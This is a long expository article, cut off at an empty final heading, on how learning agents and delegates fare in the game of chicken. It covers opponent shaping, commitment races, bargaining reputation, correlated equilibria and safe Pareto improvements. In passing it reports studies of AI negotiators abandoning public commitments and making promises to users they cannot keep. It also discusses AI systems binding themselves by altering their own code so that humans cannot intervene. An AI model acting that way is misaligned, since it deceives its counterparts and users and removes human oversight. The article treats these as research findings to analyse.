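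The payoffs Lu and colleagues measured for LOLA (first row of the table below) give a much lower share of 0.94/(0.94 + 84.99), or about 1.1%.

The difference comes from the size of the loss in a crash. A driver's principal who fields a shaper risks losing 30 for the chance to gain 20, while a principal in the LOLA tournament risks losing 85 for the chance to gain less than 1. If the drivers' payoff from a crash were −1,980 instead of −30, their principals' break-even share would also be 1%.

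How often shapers crash also matters. In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) ran a similar tournament but used a smaller learning rate in chicken because of the large payoffs. They also introduced MeVa, a shaper that learns to predict its payoffs over many future updates and changes its policy to raise them. The table compares the two tournaments.

| Shaper and tournament | Two naive learners | Shaper against naive learner | Naive learner against shaper | Two shapers | Break-even share |
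|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0.94 | −0.97 | −85.96 | 1.1% |
| LOLA, Cooijmans and colleagues | −0.05 | 0.38 | −0.40 | −1.64 | 26% |
| M-FOS, Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0.97 | −1.03 | −0.01 | none |
| MeVa, Cooijmans and colleagues | −0.05 | 0.96 | −0.98 | −0.08 | none |

In the second tournament, two LOLA agents crashed in fewer than 2% of rounds, compared with 86% in the first. LOLA also gained less than half as much from naive learners, which is why the break-even share did not rise further. The 26% is a rough estimate, since moving the −1.64 by two standard errors in either direction gives a range of 18% to 46%. The learning rate may not be the only cause of the difference between the tournaments. The agents in the second could respond to the previous round, while the earlier chicken agents may have played single rounds, although Cooijmans and colleagues describe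 their set-up as the original one.

M-FOS and MeVa have no break-even share because each rarely crashes against its own type. Each earns more than a naive learner would against either type of opponent in its row of the table. But if every principal fields M-FOS, each gets −0.01, which is no better than if all had fielded naive learners.

Choosing an agent is again a game of chicken if LOLA is also an option. M-FOS yields to LOLA, so M-FOS replaces the naive learner as the cautious choice, and a principal does better with LOLA as long as fewer than about 1% of the others field it. An M-FOS agent that also learned its starting policy beat LOLA, but Lu and colleagues don't report how two such agents fare against each other, which is what a principal would most need to know.

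### Choosing how far to look ahead

A principal that fields LOLA must also choose its look-ahead rate. In the experiment with transparent drivers, Hutter also paired exact LOLA agents that had different rates. Each row shows what an agent with that row's rate earned in the final round against the opponent in each column.

| Own rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
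| 1 | 22.50 | 9.80 | 39.99 | 39.60 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 21.17 | 39.39 | 38.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 19.94 | 9.83 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 29.43 | 19.66 |

A rate of 3 did best against rates of 1 and 3. Against 10 and 30, a rate of 1 did very slightly better, but the differences are within the margin of error. So 3 is a good choice whichever of these rates the other principal picks.

A higher look-ahead rate does not always help an agent. An agent with a rate of 10 earned nothing against one with a rate of 1, and it also lost to one with a rate of 30. Hutter suggests that a low rate adds little to naive learning, while a high rate relies too heavily on the opponent continuing in its current direction.

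The single-number model of LOLA suggests how a high rate could lose. If both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight, the push towards going straight is +42 for an agent with a rate of 1 but only +10 for an agent with a rate of 10, which already expects its opponent to yield completely. The agent with the lower rate settles on going straight first, and the other then gives way. But the model can't explain why a rate of 3 beat a rate of 1 in Hutter's experiment, because the push at a rate of 3 is only about +11. The richer policies in that experiment must therefore matter.

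The two payoffs add up to at least 39 in every pairing, so lasting crashes were rare. A principal that picks the wrong rate mostly ends up with the agent that swerves. This makes choosing a rate easier than choosing between a naive learner and a crash-prone shaper, but it doesn't raise the principals' payoffs much. If both choose a rate of 3, they don't do clearly better than two naive learners, whereas the same choice almost triples their payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

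The best rate may well be different in another game, because the step that LOLA predicts grows with the size of the payoffs.

### Tougher agents without shaping

A principal can also make an ordinary learner tougher by misinforming it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who can misreport their own payoffs to the no-regret learners that act for them. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 1/36 if both report their costs truthfully. If one firm understates its costs to its agent, the agent produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less, which can raise the firm's profit to 1/32. But if both firms understate their costs, each earns only 1/50 in the resulting equilibrium.

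The same trick works in chicken. A principal can give its naive learner the altered crash payoff from Schipper's argument, 10 instead of −30, and a correctly informed naive opponent will yield to that learner. If both principals do this, both learners go straight and crash. The principals' payoffs are again 40, 20, 0 and −30, so the break-even share of misinformed learners is also 40%.

In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) study learning rules that use only a player's own past actions and payoffs and that lead a group to the highest total payoff. They prove that for any such rule, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another rule.

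Under one well-known rule of this kind, a player only needs to change a parameter to make the group maximise a weighted total in which that player's payoff counts for more. With the drivers' payoffs, the unweighted total is highest when both swerve. If A's payoff counts more than three times as much as B's, the weighted total is highest when A goes straight and B swerves. But if both principals raise the parameter to its maximum, the weights are equal again and both drivers swerve. So competition between principals to field the more selfish agent doesn't have to end in a crash.

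### What principals know and what they pay

A principal can use the break-even share only if it has some idea of the mix of opponents. An estimate of the expected share is enough, because each agent's average payoff is linear in σ. But a small share is hard to estimate. If 1.1% of opponents were LOLA agents, a principal would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting none in 100 matches.

Fielding a shaper by mistake also lowers a principal's payoff much more than fielding a naive learner by mistake. With the payoffs from the first LOLA tournament, a principal that fields a naive learner when all its opponents are naive earns 0.94 less per round than it would with LOLA. If 5% of opponents are LOLA agents, a principal that fields LOLA averages about 3.4 less than it would with a naive learner.

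Knowing the mix of opponents may not be enough for a principal to get good results from M-FOS or MeVa. Cooijmans and colleagues trained separate MeVa models for naive learners and for other MeVa agents, and M-FOS was also trained differently for these two kinds of opponent. A principal that doesn't know which kind it will face therefore can't count on the good result in both cases.

The calculation also assumes that principals can't change agents during the game. Suppose instead that two shapers crash for a fraction f of the game, until one principal switches to a naive learner, which yields. If each principal is equally likely to switch, a shaper averages 20 − 50f against another shaper, and the break-even share becomes 0.4/f. That share is 50% if the crashes last for 80% of the game. If they last for less than 40%, a shaper is the better choice whatever the mix. Being able to switch therefore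 makes shapers more attractive, although each principal would still prefer the other to do it.

In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested agents that choose an objective for their exact LOLA updates at the start of each episode. An agent can try to raise its own payoff, raise the lower of the two payoffs, or make the payoffs more equal, and it gradually favours the objectives that have earned it the most. Against naive learners, these agents learned to pursue their own payoff and did as well as ordinary exact LOLA. Against each other, they switched to a mixture of the other two objectives and avoided the crash that ordinary exact LOLA agents suffered at the same settings. Both policies were reset after each episode, so an early crash did no lasting damage. A principal whose agent may not survive its first crash therefore can't rely on this method.

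Finally, principals may not bear the full loss from a crash. Crashes during learning don't count against Hutter's principals, since only the final round is scored, though Hutter reports similar results for total payoffs over long enough training. The problem is larger if other people bear the loss. A crash leaves a driver 30 points worse off than yielding would. If an insurer or the public absorbs 20 of those points, the break-even share rises from 40% to 20/(20 + 10), or two-thirds. If they absorb all 30, fielding a shaper is never the worse choice.

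When principals bear the losses from crashes, they can lose little on average even if crashes are severe, because the severity keeps shapers rare. At the break-even share in the first LOLA tournament, each principal loses about 0.01 per round compared with a population of naive learners, whereas the drivers' principals lose 8. If others bear all the losses, the severity of a crash doesn't change principals' incentive to field shapers.

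## Commitment races and how far the comparison holds

A shaper stands firm until its opponent learns to yield. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can win faster, because an opponent who sees this knows at once that the driver can't swerve. Giving up an option in this way is a commitment. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, much as two LOLA agents do.

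### Binding oneself

Economists trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

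One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't get the lower price just by insisting on it. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller sees the bet, he can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

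Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times, and whoever loses it last decides the outcome. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that decision to the other driver, who has to yield if he realises what has happened. The first driver then gets T, his Stackelberg payoff.

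Schelling also imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. The first firm offer then wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But an offer made by letter binds the writer when he signs it, and the other side learns of it only on delivery. If two letters with incompatible prices cross in the post, both sides are bound and there is no sale. A bargainer who can't receive letters has an advantage if the other side knows this, because nothing the other side writes can deter him.

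### The race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. It considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects them to work, and gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse. The first to commit can therefore control what the other does. Each agent can foresee this and so has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully. If two agents commit without knowing of each other's commitments, they may lock in an outcome disastrous for both.

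The drivers' payoffs show roughly how strong the pressure to commit is. Suppose A can throw out its wheel now, but B may have already done so out of A's sight, with probability c. If A waits, it gets 0 if B has committed. If B hasn't, assume A has an even chance of winning, which is worth 20. A principal choosing between a shaper and a naive learner faces the same payoffs, so committing is better for A if c is below 0.4.

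Kokotajlo accepts that agents will also want to learn more before doing anything drastic. The race makes them commit earlier than they otherwise would, although both would be better off if both thought for longer.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. An agent that avoids finding out about its opponent can't be deterred, like Schelling's bargainer who receives no letters.

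Commitments can collide even when they are defensive. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When the systems meet years later, this difference leads to war.

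Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and critics have challenged each step of the argument.

### Would anyone believe the commitment?

A player who promises to crash has a strong incentive to break the promise when the moment comes. Even the house buyer's bet may not hold. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing.

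Current AI agents' promises are not obviously more reliable. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, has a category called "agreement abandonment" for agents that publicly commit to one allocation and then submit another without warning. *Empty Commitments* (2026) proposes a measure of how often AI agents promise users something they can't deliver.

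In chicken, however, a commitment does not need to be very credible. If A would swerve when bluffing, B should yield once it thinks the chance that A is committed exceeds the yielding threshold, which is 1/4 for the drivers and 1/100 in Lu and colleagues' matrix. But if A loses nothing by bluffing, an announcement may not change B's estimate.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could go beyond a promise and commit itself by altering its own code, and that others may be able to verify the change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents. A principal that keeps the power to replace its agent can end a series of crashes, but an opponent that knows this has less reason to yield.

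### Refusing to yield

An opponent could also refuse to reward hasty commitments. Suppose B considers a coin toss fair, with the winner going straight and the loser swerving, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 20. If A commits to going straight anyway, B goes straight with probability 2/7. A then averages 40 − 70 × 2/7 = 20, the same as from the coin toss. If B went straight with a slightly higher probability, A would do worse by committing.

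B's average payoff against a committed driver is 8.6 lower under this policy than if it swerved. The policy can still be better overall if it deters enough other drivers from committing. Suppose that every driver commits against one known to yield, but that against one known to refuse, some still commit and the rest accept the coin toss. Refusing is then better than yielding as long as fewer than 70% still commit.

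DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that this solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy or adapts to those who do. B has decided not to adapt to A's policy but expects A to adapt to B's. A may reason the same way and make its own unconditional demand.

DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all arrive at the same idea of fairness. Even if they share an ideal of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or expect different opponents. Both sides may regret a crash even though each made a reasonable gamble given what it knew. Still, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one.

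*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, questions whether agents need to hurry to commit. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it doesn't look at the other agent's commitment first. This would prevent rash commitments, but both agents would still commit without knowing what the other had chosen.

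The post therefore also tries to limit the damage from a collision. Two agents each commit to demanding a share of a pie, and to destroying part of the other's share if the demands overlap. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, which is a small loss. The loss grows quickly as the demands rise. If both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. The drivers in chicken can't moderate their demands, because each can only go straight or swerve.

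A note added to the post within days describes a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by making an exception for opponents that committed without knowing about it, because yielding to them would avoid a fight and couldn't have encouraged them to commit. But if agents make this exception, blind commitment wins again.

### Committing only on conditions

Perhaps an agent could commit to going straight unless its opponent has already done so. Conditional commitments work well in the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in that game, but that mutual cooperation is stable if each player commits to cooperate provided the other does too.

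DiGiovanni argues that bargaining is harder than the prisoner's dilemma because the players disagree about which outcome to aim for. In the dilemma, both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it, whereas in chicken each wants to be the one who goes straight. A driver with a conditional commitment yields to one with an unconditional commitment. If two conditional drivers toss a coin to decide who goes straight, each has an expected payoff of 20, so committing unconditionally is again the better choice if fewer than 40% of opponents do so.

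The same difficulty affects "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about their opponent. DiGiovanni accepts that such an agent might avoid foolish commitments by working out what a wiser version of itself would have committed to. But if two updateless agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are again playing chicken with simultaneous moves.

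Conditional commitments also require each side to know what the other has committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

### M-FOS against LOLA

The closest experimental parallel to a commitment race is the match between M-FOS and LOLA in the 2022 tournament by Lu and colleagues. M-FOS, the more sophisticated shaper, beat LOLA −0.73 to −2.09 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.19 to −0.19 in matching pennies. But in chicken it yielded and lost −0.94 to 0.87, because after a single update LOLA was usually going straight.

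When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its first policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. The rest of its method was the same, so the change in result came from the first policy.

M-MAML's results also suggest that timing mattered more than sophistication. M-MAML is a naive learner apart from its choice of starting policy. It lost to M-FOS (−1.08 to 0.86), but it scored better against LOLA than the ordinary M-FOS did (−0.42 versus −0.94). Lu and colleagues attribute this to M-MAML's ability to influence LOLA before LOLA's first update.

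When M-FOS moved first by choosing its initial policy, the two agents' combined payoff fell from −0.07 to −1.0, which means crashes rose from about one round in 3,000 to one in 200.

A simple calculation suggests that these crashes happened in the first episode, before LOLA's first update. LOLA's random starting policy goes straight half the time on average. If M-FOS always goes straight and LOLA always swerves after its first update, they crash in half of the first episode's rounds and never again. M-FOS then averages −49.5 in the first episode and 1 in each of the other 99, or 0.495 overall. LOLA averages −50.5 and then −1, or −1.495 overall. These averages round to the published scores of 0.5 and −1.5.

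LOLA's formula also predicts that LOLA would swerve, because its shaping term nearly vanishes against an opponent that is almost certain to go straight. Lu and colleagues don't report the scores for each episode, so this is a reconstruction, and it assumes that the first episode counted towards the average. If it is right, the whole loss came from that episode, when M-FOS was already going straight and LOLA could not yet respond. Schelling's bargainers run the same risk when one has sent a commitment by letter and the other has not yet received it.

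On these assumptions, M-FOS gets 49 less in the first episode than it would by swerving, and 2 more in every later episode than it would by yielding to LOLA. Its total is ahead from the 26th episode onwards. Moving first therefore left it better off in a match of 100 episodes, but would not have done so in a match of 20.

However, neither agent was racing in Kokotajlo's sense. LOLA went straight because its formula predicted that this would make its opponent yield, not to pre-empt a commitment by M-FOS. M-FOS learned its opening by practicing against LOLA, so the opening was already adapted to that kind of opponent. A closer test would pair two agents that choose their first policies without such practice.

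### Learning is not believing

If two shapers are crashing, further learning may lead one of them to yield, as it did after about 17 updates in the earlier example with exact LOLA. A commitment is supposed to rule out such a change, so two drivers without steering wheels could not avoid a crash this way.

In practice, the difference is one of degree. The house buyer's commitment lasts only until someone persuades the third party to cancel the bet. The two first-order LOLA agents were much harder to move, since they would have needed about 50 trillion naive updates to become undecided again. Schelling notes that commitments often become firm gradually, and that neither side may know exactly how strong they are. An opponent mainly needs to know whether the other's firmness will outlast the game.

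Shaping also differs from commitment because it changes what the opponent experiences, while commitment changes what the opponent believes. The fictitious player that started with ten imagined swerves yielded only after four crashes, in which A lost 120 points. If B instead sees A throw out its steering wheel and understands what this means, A can get 40 from the first round. Commitment can therefore work even if the first crash would end the game.

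A commitment has no effect on an opponent that doesn't notice or understand it. Fictitious play only counts moves, so a missing steering wheel doesn't affect its choice. Schelling observes that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. A shaper, however, can succeed against a learner that understands nothing about the shaper.

The two methods therefore call for different defences. Learning slowly can protect an agent from a shaper, but it doesn't help an agent that already knows its opponent can't swerve, because swerving is then the better reply. Refusing to receive messages can protect an agent from a commitment, since the other side gains nothing from a commitment the agent doesn't know about. A learner that refuses messages can still be shaped, because crashes lower its payoff and push it towards swerving.

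Two LOLA agents crash partly because each mistakes the other for a naive learner, but two agents in a commitment race can crash without any such mistake. If each correctly believes there is a 30% chance that the other has already committed, committing is the better gamble for both, so sometimes both will commit and crash.

### Agents that read each other

The gap narrows if agents can read each other's policies, because an agent can then respond to a firm policy without first suffering from it. *Modal Chicken* examines an extreme case where programs choose their moves by proving theorems about each other's source code. SwerveBot always swerves and NerveBot never does. CarefulBot is meant to swerve only if its opponent goes straight. AstuteBot goes straight if it can prove that its opponent would swerve in response. The table combines the post's results with the drivers' payoffs to show what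 the program in each row earns.

| | Against SwerveBot | Against NerveBot | Against CarefulBot | Against AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NerveBot | 40 | −30 | 40 | 40 |
| CarefulBot | 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| AstuteBot | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

Like SwerveBot, NerveBot does no reasoning, but both programs that reason give way to it because they can prove that it will go straight. Its code therefore works as a commitment. AstuteBot exploits CarefulBot, whose code shows that it will yield. The post's proofs are tentative, so the two lower rows are less certain than the others.

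NerveBot does badly only against another NerveBot. If all opponents are NerveBots or AstuteBots, someone choosing between the two programs does better with NerveBot when fewer than a quarter of opponents are NerveBots, which is the same as the drivers' yielding threshold. Reading an opponent's code prevents crashes between a stubborn program and a careful one, but it also makes stubbornness more rewarding.

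M-FOS and Hutter's transparent drivers had limited forms of this ability. In the matrix games, M-FOS could see that LOLA was going straight and didn't have to infer it from crashes, which may be why the ordinary version yielded with so few crashes.

However, an agent's current policy shows only what it will do now, not whether it is committed to doing the same after a few crashes. If B can also read A's learning rule, it may discover that A would soon yield, and decide to hold out. Greater transparency can therefore strengthen an agent's position if it really can't change its policy, but weaken it if it can.

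### When both sides may be stubborn

A collision need not be permanent if at least one side is only pretending to be committed. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses this case with a model in which two players divide a surplus. Each has a small chance of being an obstinate type, which always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible player can imitate an obstinate one, so neither side can tell at first whether the other is obstinate. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each player waits for the other to concede, and the delay leaves both worse off.

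Suppose that A demands a share α_A and B demands α_B. A can concede now and take 1 − α_B. By waiting, A loses interest on that share at its discount rate r_A, but gains α_A + α_B − 1 if B concedes first. In equilibrium, B concedes at the rate that makes A indifferent between conceding and waiting:

λ_B = r_A(1 − α_B) / (α_A + α_B − 1).

A's rate of concession has the same form with the letters swapped. As time passes without a concession, each player becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. Abreu and Gul proved that both must become certain at the same moment, after which neither concedes. If one player's reputation would take longer to reach that point, that player must concede at the start with enough probability to make up the difference.

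Suppose that both demand 60% and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. A discounts the future at 6% a day and B at 5%. The formula gives concession rates of 10% a day for A and 12% for B. A is in the weaker position because it is less patient, and it gives in immediately with probability 54%. If it doesn't, the wait can last up to 38 days, after which both players are certainly obstinate. A flexible A can expect 40% of the surplus and a flexible B about 51%, so about 9% is lost to delay.

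If the chance of obstinacy is one in a million, A gives in immediately 90% of the time and the loss falls to about 2%. Abreu and Gul showed more generally that delay disappears as obstinate types become rare. If players can choose from many possible demands, their shares in this limit are inversely proportional to their discount rates, which would give A 5/11 of the surplus and B 6/11.

This model is more hopeful than a commitment race because most players can still back down. With a 1% chance of obstinacy on each side, only one pair in 10,000 is certain never to agree. If both players have bound themselves to incompatible demands, agreement is impossible for every pair. The model also assumes that a clash only delays agreement, whereas in chicken the drivers may not survive the first crash.

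## Ways to avoid the crash without always yielding

An agent that always swerves never crashes, but it gets a payoff of only 0 against any opponent that goes straight. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid crashes while giving up less payoff. An agent can use some of them on its own, while others require the principals to agree before play begins.

### Conceding only to committed opponents

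An agent can try to work out what kind of opponent it faces and swerve only if that opponent is sure to go straight. Gallego and colleagues' type-inferring agent did this against LOQA. The method doesn't require the opponent's cooperation, only evidence, which may come from a few crashes or from reading the opponent's policy.

Its weakness is that it rewards aggression. An agent that never swerves gets 40 from every agent of this kind, as NerveBot did from AstuteBot. If principals copy whatever earns more, such agents will spread until they make up a quarter of the population, and everyone will again average 22.5, as in the mixed equilibrium. Better prediction doesn't remove this incentive, since COLA's riders were too aggressive even when they predicted each other correctly.

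### Practising against other shapers

Lu and colleagues prepared M-FOS for other shapers by gradually changing its training opponents. An M-FOS agent trains against a naive learner with probability λ and against another M-FOS agent otherwise. λ starts at 1 and falls to 0, slowly enough for the agents to stay close to their best play against the current mix of opponents. Two agents that learn only from each other can develop very different strategies depending on where they start, and the early matches against naive learners give both a common starting point.

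In the chicken matrix used to test M-FOS, a shaper that always goes straight gets 1 against a naive learner and −100 against another shaper that does the same. A cautious agent gets about 0 and −1 against those two opponents. The two strategies do equally well when 1% of opponents always go straight, so caution becomes the better strategy soon after λ drops below 1. By the end of training, two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 each, or about one crash in 10,000 rounds.

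That score comes from agents that trained together and may not carry over to agents that trained apart. Suppose each training run produces one agent that always goes straight and one that always swerves. If we pair agents at random from different runs, a quarter of the pairs crash, and the average score falls to −25. The result would carry over better if the agents had learned to respond to each other's starting policies, which M-FOS can observe in the matrix games.

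Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested this kind of transfer with LOLA, though not in chicken. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate runs cooperated as well as agents that had trained together. They also tested repeated Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Different runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs sometimes failed to meet. Chicken has the same conflict over which equilibrium to play, but a much worse penalty when both players insist on the one they prefer.

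An aggressive opponent can also exploit M-FOS by moving first, as LOLA did when M-FOS started from a random policy.

### A shared random signal

Two drivers could toss a coin to decide who goes straight. Neither gains by disobeying alone, and each averages 20. They can do better with a device that sends each a private instruction. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974. Game theorists call any such arrangement a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying alone.

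Suppose the device picks "both swerve" with probability a and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability b, so that a + 2b = 1. A driver whose instruction is to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 40 by obeying and 30 by disobeying. A driver whose instruction is to swerve can't tell whether the other will swerve too. Obeying is at least as good as disobeying if

30a ≥ 40a − 30b, or a ≤ 3b.

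Each driver averages 30a + 40b = 30 − 20b. The best device therefore makes b as small as the condition allows, which gives b = 0.2 and a = 0.6. Both drivers swerve in 60% of rounds, each goes straight alone in 20%, and each averages 26. Adding crashes with probability c would lower the average to at most 26 − 56c.

Each driver is told to swerve in 80% of rounds. In those rounds, the other driver swerves with probability 3/4, so obeying gives 30 × 3/4 = 22.5, and disobeying gives the same, 40 × 3/4 − 30 × 1/4 = 22.5. In the remaining 20% of rounds, the driver goes straight and gets 40. The average payoff is 0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 26.

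The device has to show each driver only their own instruction, because if both could see that it had picked "both swerve", each would want to go straight. Private instructions don't help in a strict hawk–dove game, such as the matrix of Lu and colleagues, because every outcome without a fight has the same total payoff, so a fair coin does as well as any device.

The drivers must also trust the device, and the better arrangement is easier to exploit. For example, A could ignore its instructions and always go straight while B keeps obeying.

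| Arrangement | Each driver if both obey | A if it always goes straight | B if it keeps obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Private instructions | 26 | 26 | −6 |

With private instructions, A loses nothing by ignoring the device. If B is a learner, it will eventually notice that A never swerves and give way, raising A's payoff to 40. A correlated equilibrium prevents an opponent from gaining by disobeying while B keeps obeying, but a shaper disobeys to change B's behaviour. The coin toss offers more protection because A loses 15 per round while B holds firm. Even so, B must keep obeying for at least four-sevenths of the game to make A's aggression unprofitable.

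### Right of way

Ownership can replace the coin. Under the convention Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", the owner fights and the intruder retreats. If each animal is the owner half the time, two bourgeois animals average V/2 each and never fight.

A hawk among bourgeois animals gets V when it is the owner and (V − C)/2 when it is the intruder, for an average of (3V − C)/4. This is less than the V/2 that bourgeois animals average against each other when the prize V is smaller than the injury C. A dove averages only V/4, so neither can spread through a bourgeois population. For the drivers, the convention works just like the coin toss, and an opponent that always goes straight averages 5 against it until the other side gives up the convention.

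Both sides also need to agree on who the owner is. Suppose each driver independently mistakes its role with probability e. There is then an e(1 − e) chance that both think they have the right of way and crash, and an equal chance that both think they don't and swerve. If e is 10%, they crash in 9% of rounds and average 16.4 instead of 20.

If each driver is wrong about who has the right of way with probability e, a driver who believes it has the right of way will meet another who believes the same with probability 2e(1 − e). Once this probability passes the yielding threshold, swerving is the better choice and the convention breaks down. The drivers' convention can survive an error rate of up to about 15%, but in the matrix of Lu and colleagues the limit is about 0.5%. A worse crash makes a convention more valuable but lowers the error rate it can survive.

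The errors may not be independent either, because each side gains if the other accepts its claim. If both claim ownership, they are back in the original game. The cue should be one that both can check and neither can easily change, such as who arrived first. Both sides must also follow the same convention. If one driver follows the bourgeois rule and the other follows the reverse, they crash half the time and both swerve the other half.

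### Different notions of fairness

When the game is symmetric, a fair coin toss is an obvious way to decide who yields. Stastny and colleagues note that in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, it is optimal under every impartial measure of the players' joint welfare. In an asymmetric game, the optimal choice can depend on which reasonable measure is used.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example of how two defensible ideas of fairness could cause crashes in chicken. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only player 1 goes straight, player 1 gets 6 and player 2 gets 1. If only player 2 does, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5. To maximise the total, player 1 should always go straight. To make the worse-off player as well off as possible, a lottery should let player 1 go straight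 with probability 4/9 and player 2 with probability 5/9, which gives each about 3.2 on average. If player 1 follows the first rule and player 2 the second, they crash in five rounds out of nine on average.

Stastny and colleagues tested agents with such disagreements in an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and a coin-collecting grid game. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen welfare measure and punishes defection. Pairs of agents did much worse when their measures differed than when they matched. In the grid game, some agents also mistook the other's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

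The proposed remedy gives each agent a set of acceptable welfare measures. If its opponent seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only what looks like real defection. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But less flexible opponents can exploit this approach, because an agent that accepts two measures will end up following whichever one they insist on. A principal therefore gains by giving its agent a small set.

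### Replacing the crash

A coin toss, a right of way and a fairness rule all settle who yields, but an agent that expects to win anyway has no reason to accept any of them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if both players expect to win, neither will want a coin toss, and that players may fake this confidence as a bargaining tactic.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, try to make the crash less harmful without settling who yields. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off, and may leave some better off, no matter how they would have played without it.

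In their main example, two countries want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both delegates have one. This leaves them in a game of chicken with the same yielding threshold as the drivers', 1/4. The two countries then agree to tell their delegates to leave the armies at home but still treat a clash of demands as if it were a war.

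| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

The delegates' second game has the same payoffs as the first, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will play it the same way. If the delegates would have gone to war, both now send a leader with a demand, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All other outcomes have the same payoffs as before. At the mixed equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to predict what its delegate will do, but each must make its instruction conditional on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed opponent.

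*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the same general approach to people who choose the rules others play by. Those choosing can sometimes tell that one game is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

Delegates must really value a harmless clash as if it were a war, which can be hard to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore proposes commitments that others can check afterwards. The players first promise which real actions, or lottery over real actions, will follow each result of a "token game". They then play the token game by writing down moves that have no effect in themselves.

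In the paper's example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free sea route. A naval clash gives each country a payoff of −10. The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so a win is still worth 5, but yielding is worth 2 instead of 0. The paper gives −5.5 as the payoff from a clash in the token game, but its formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve with an equal chance of a naval clash or joint control. With −5.5, the yielding threshold would change and the two games would no longer be strategically equivalent.

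### When there is no milder conflict

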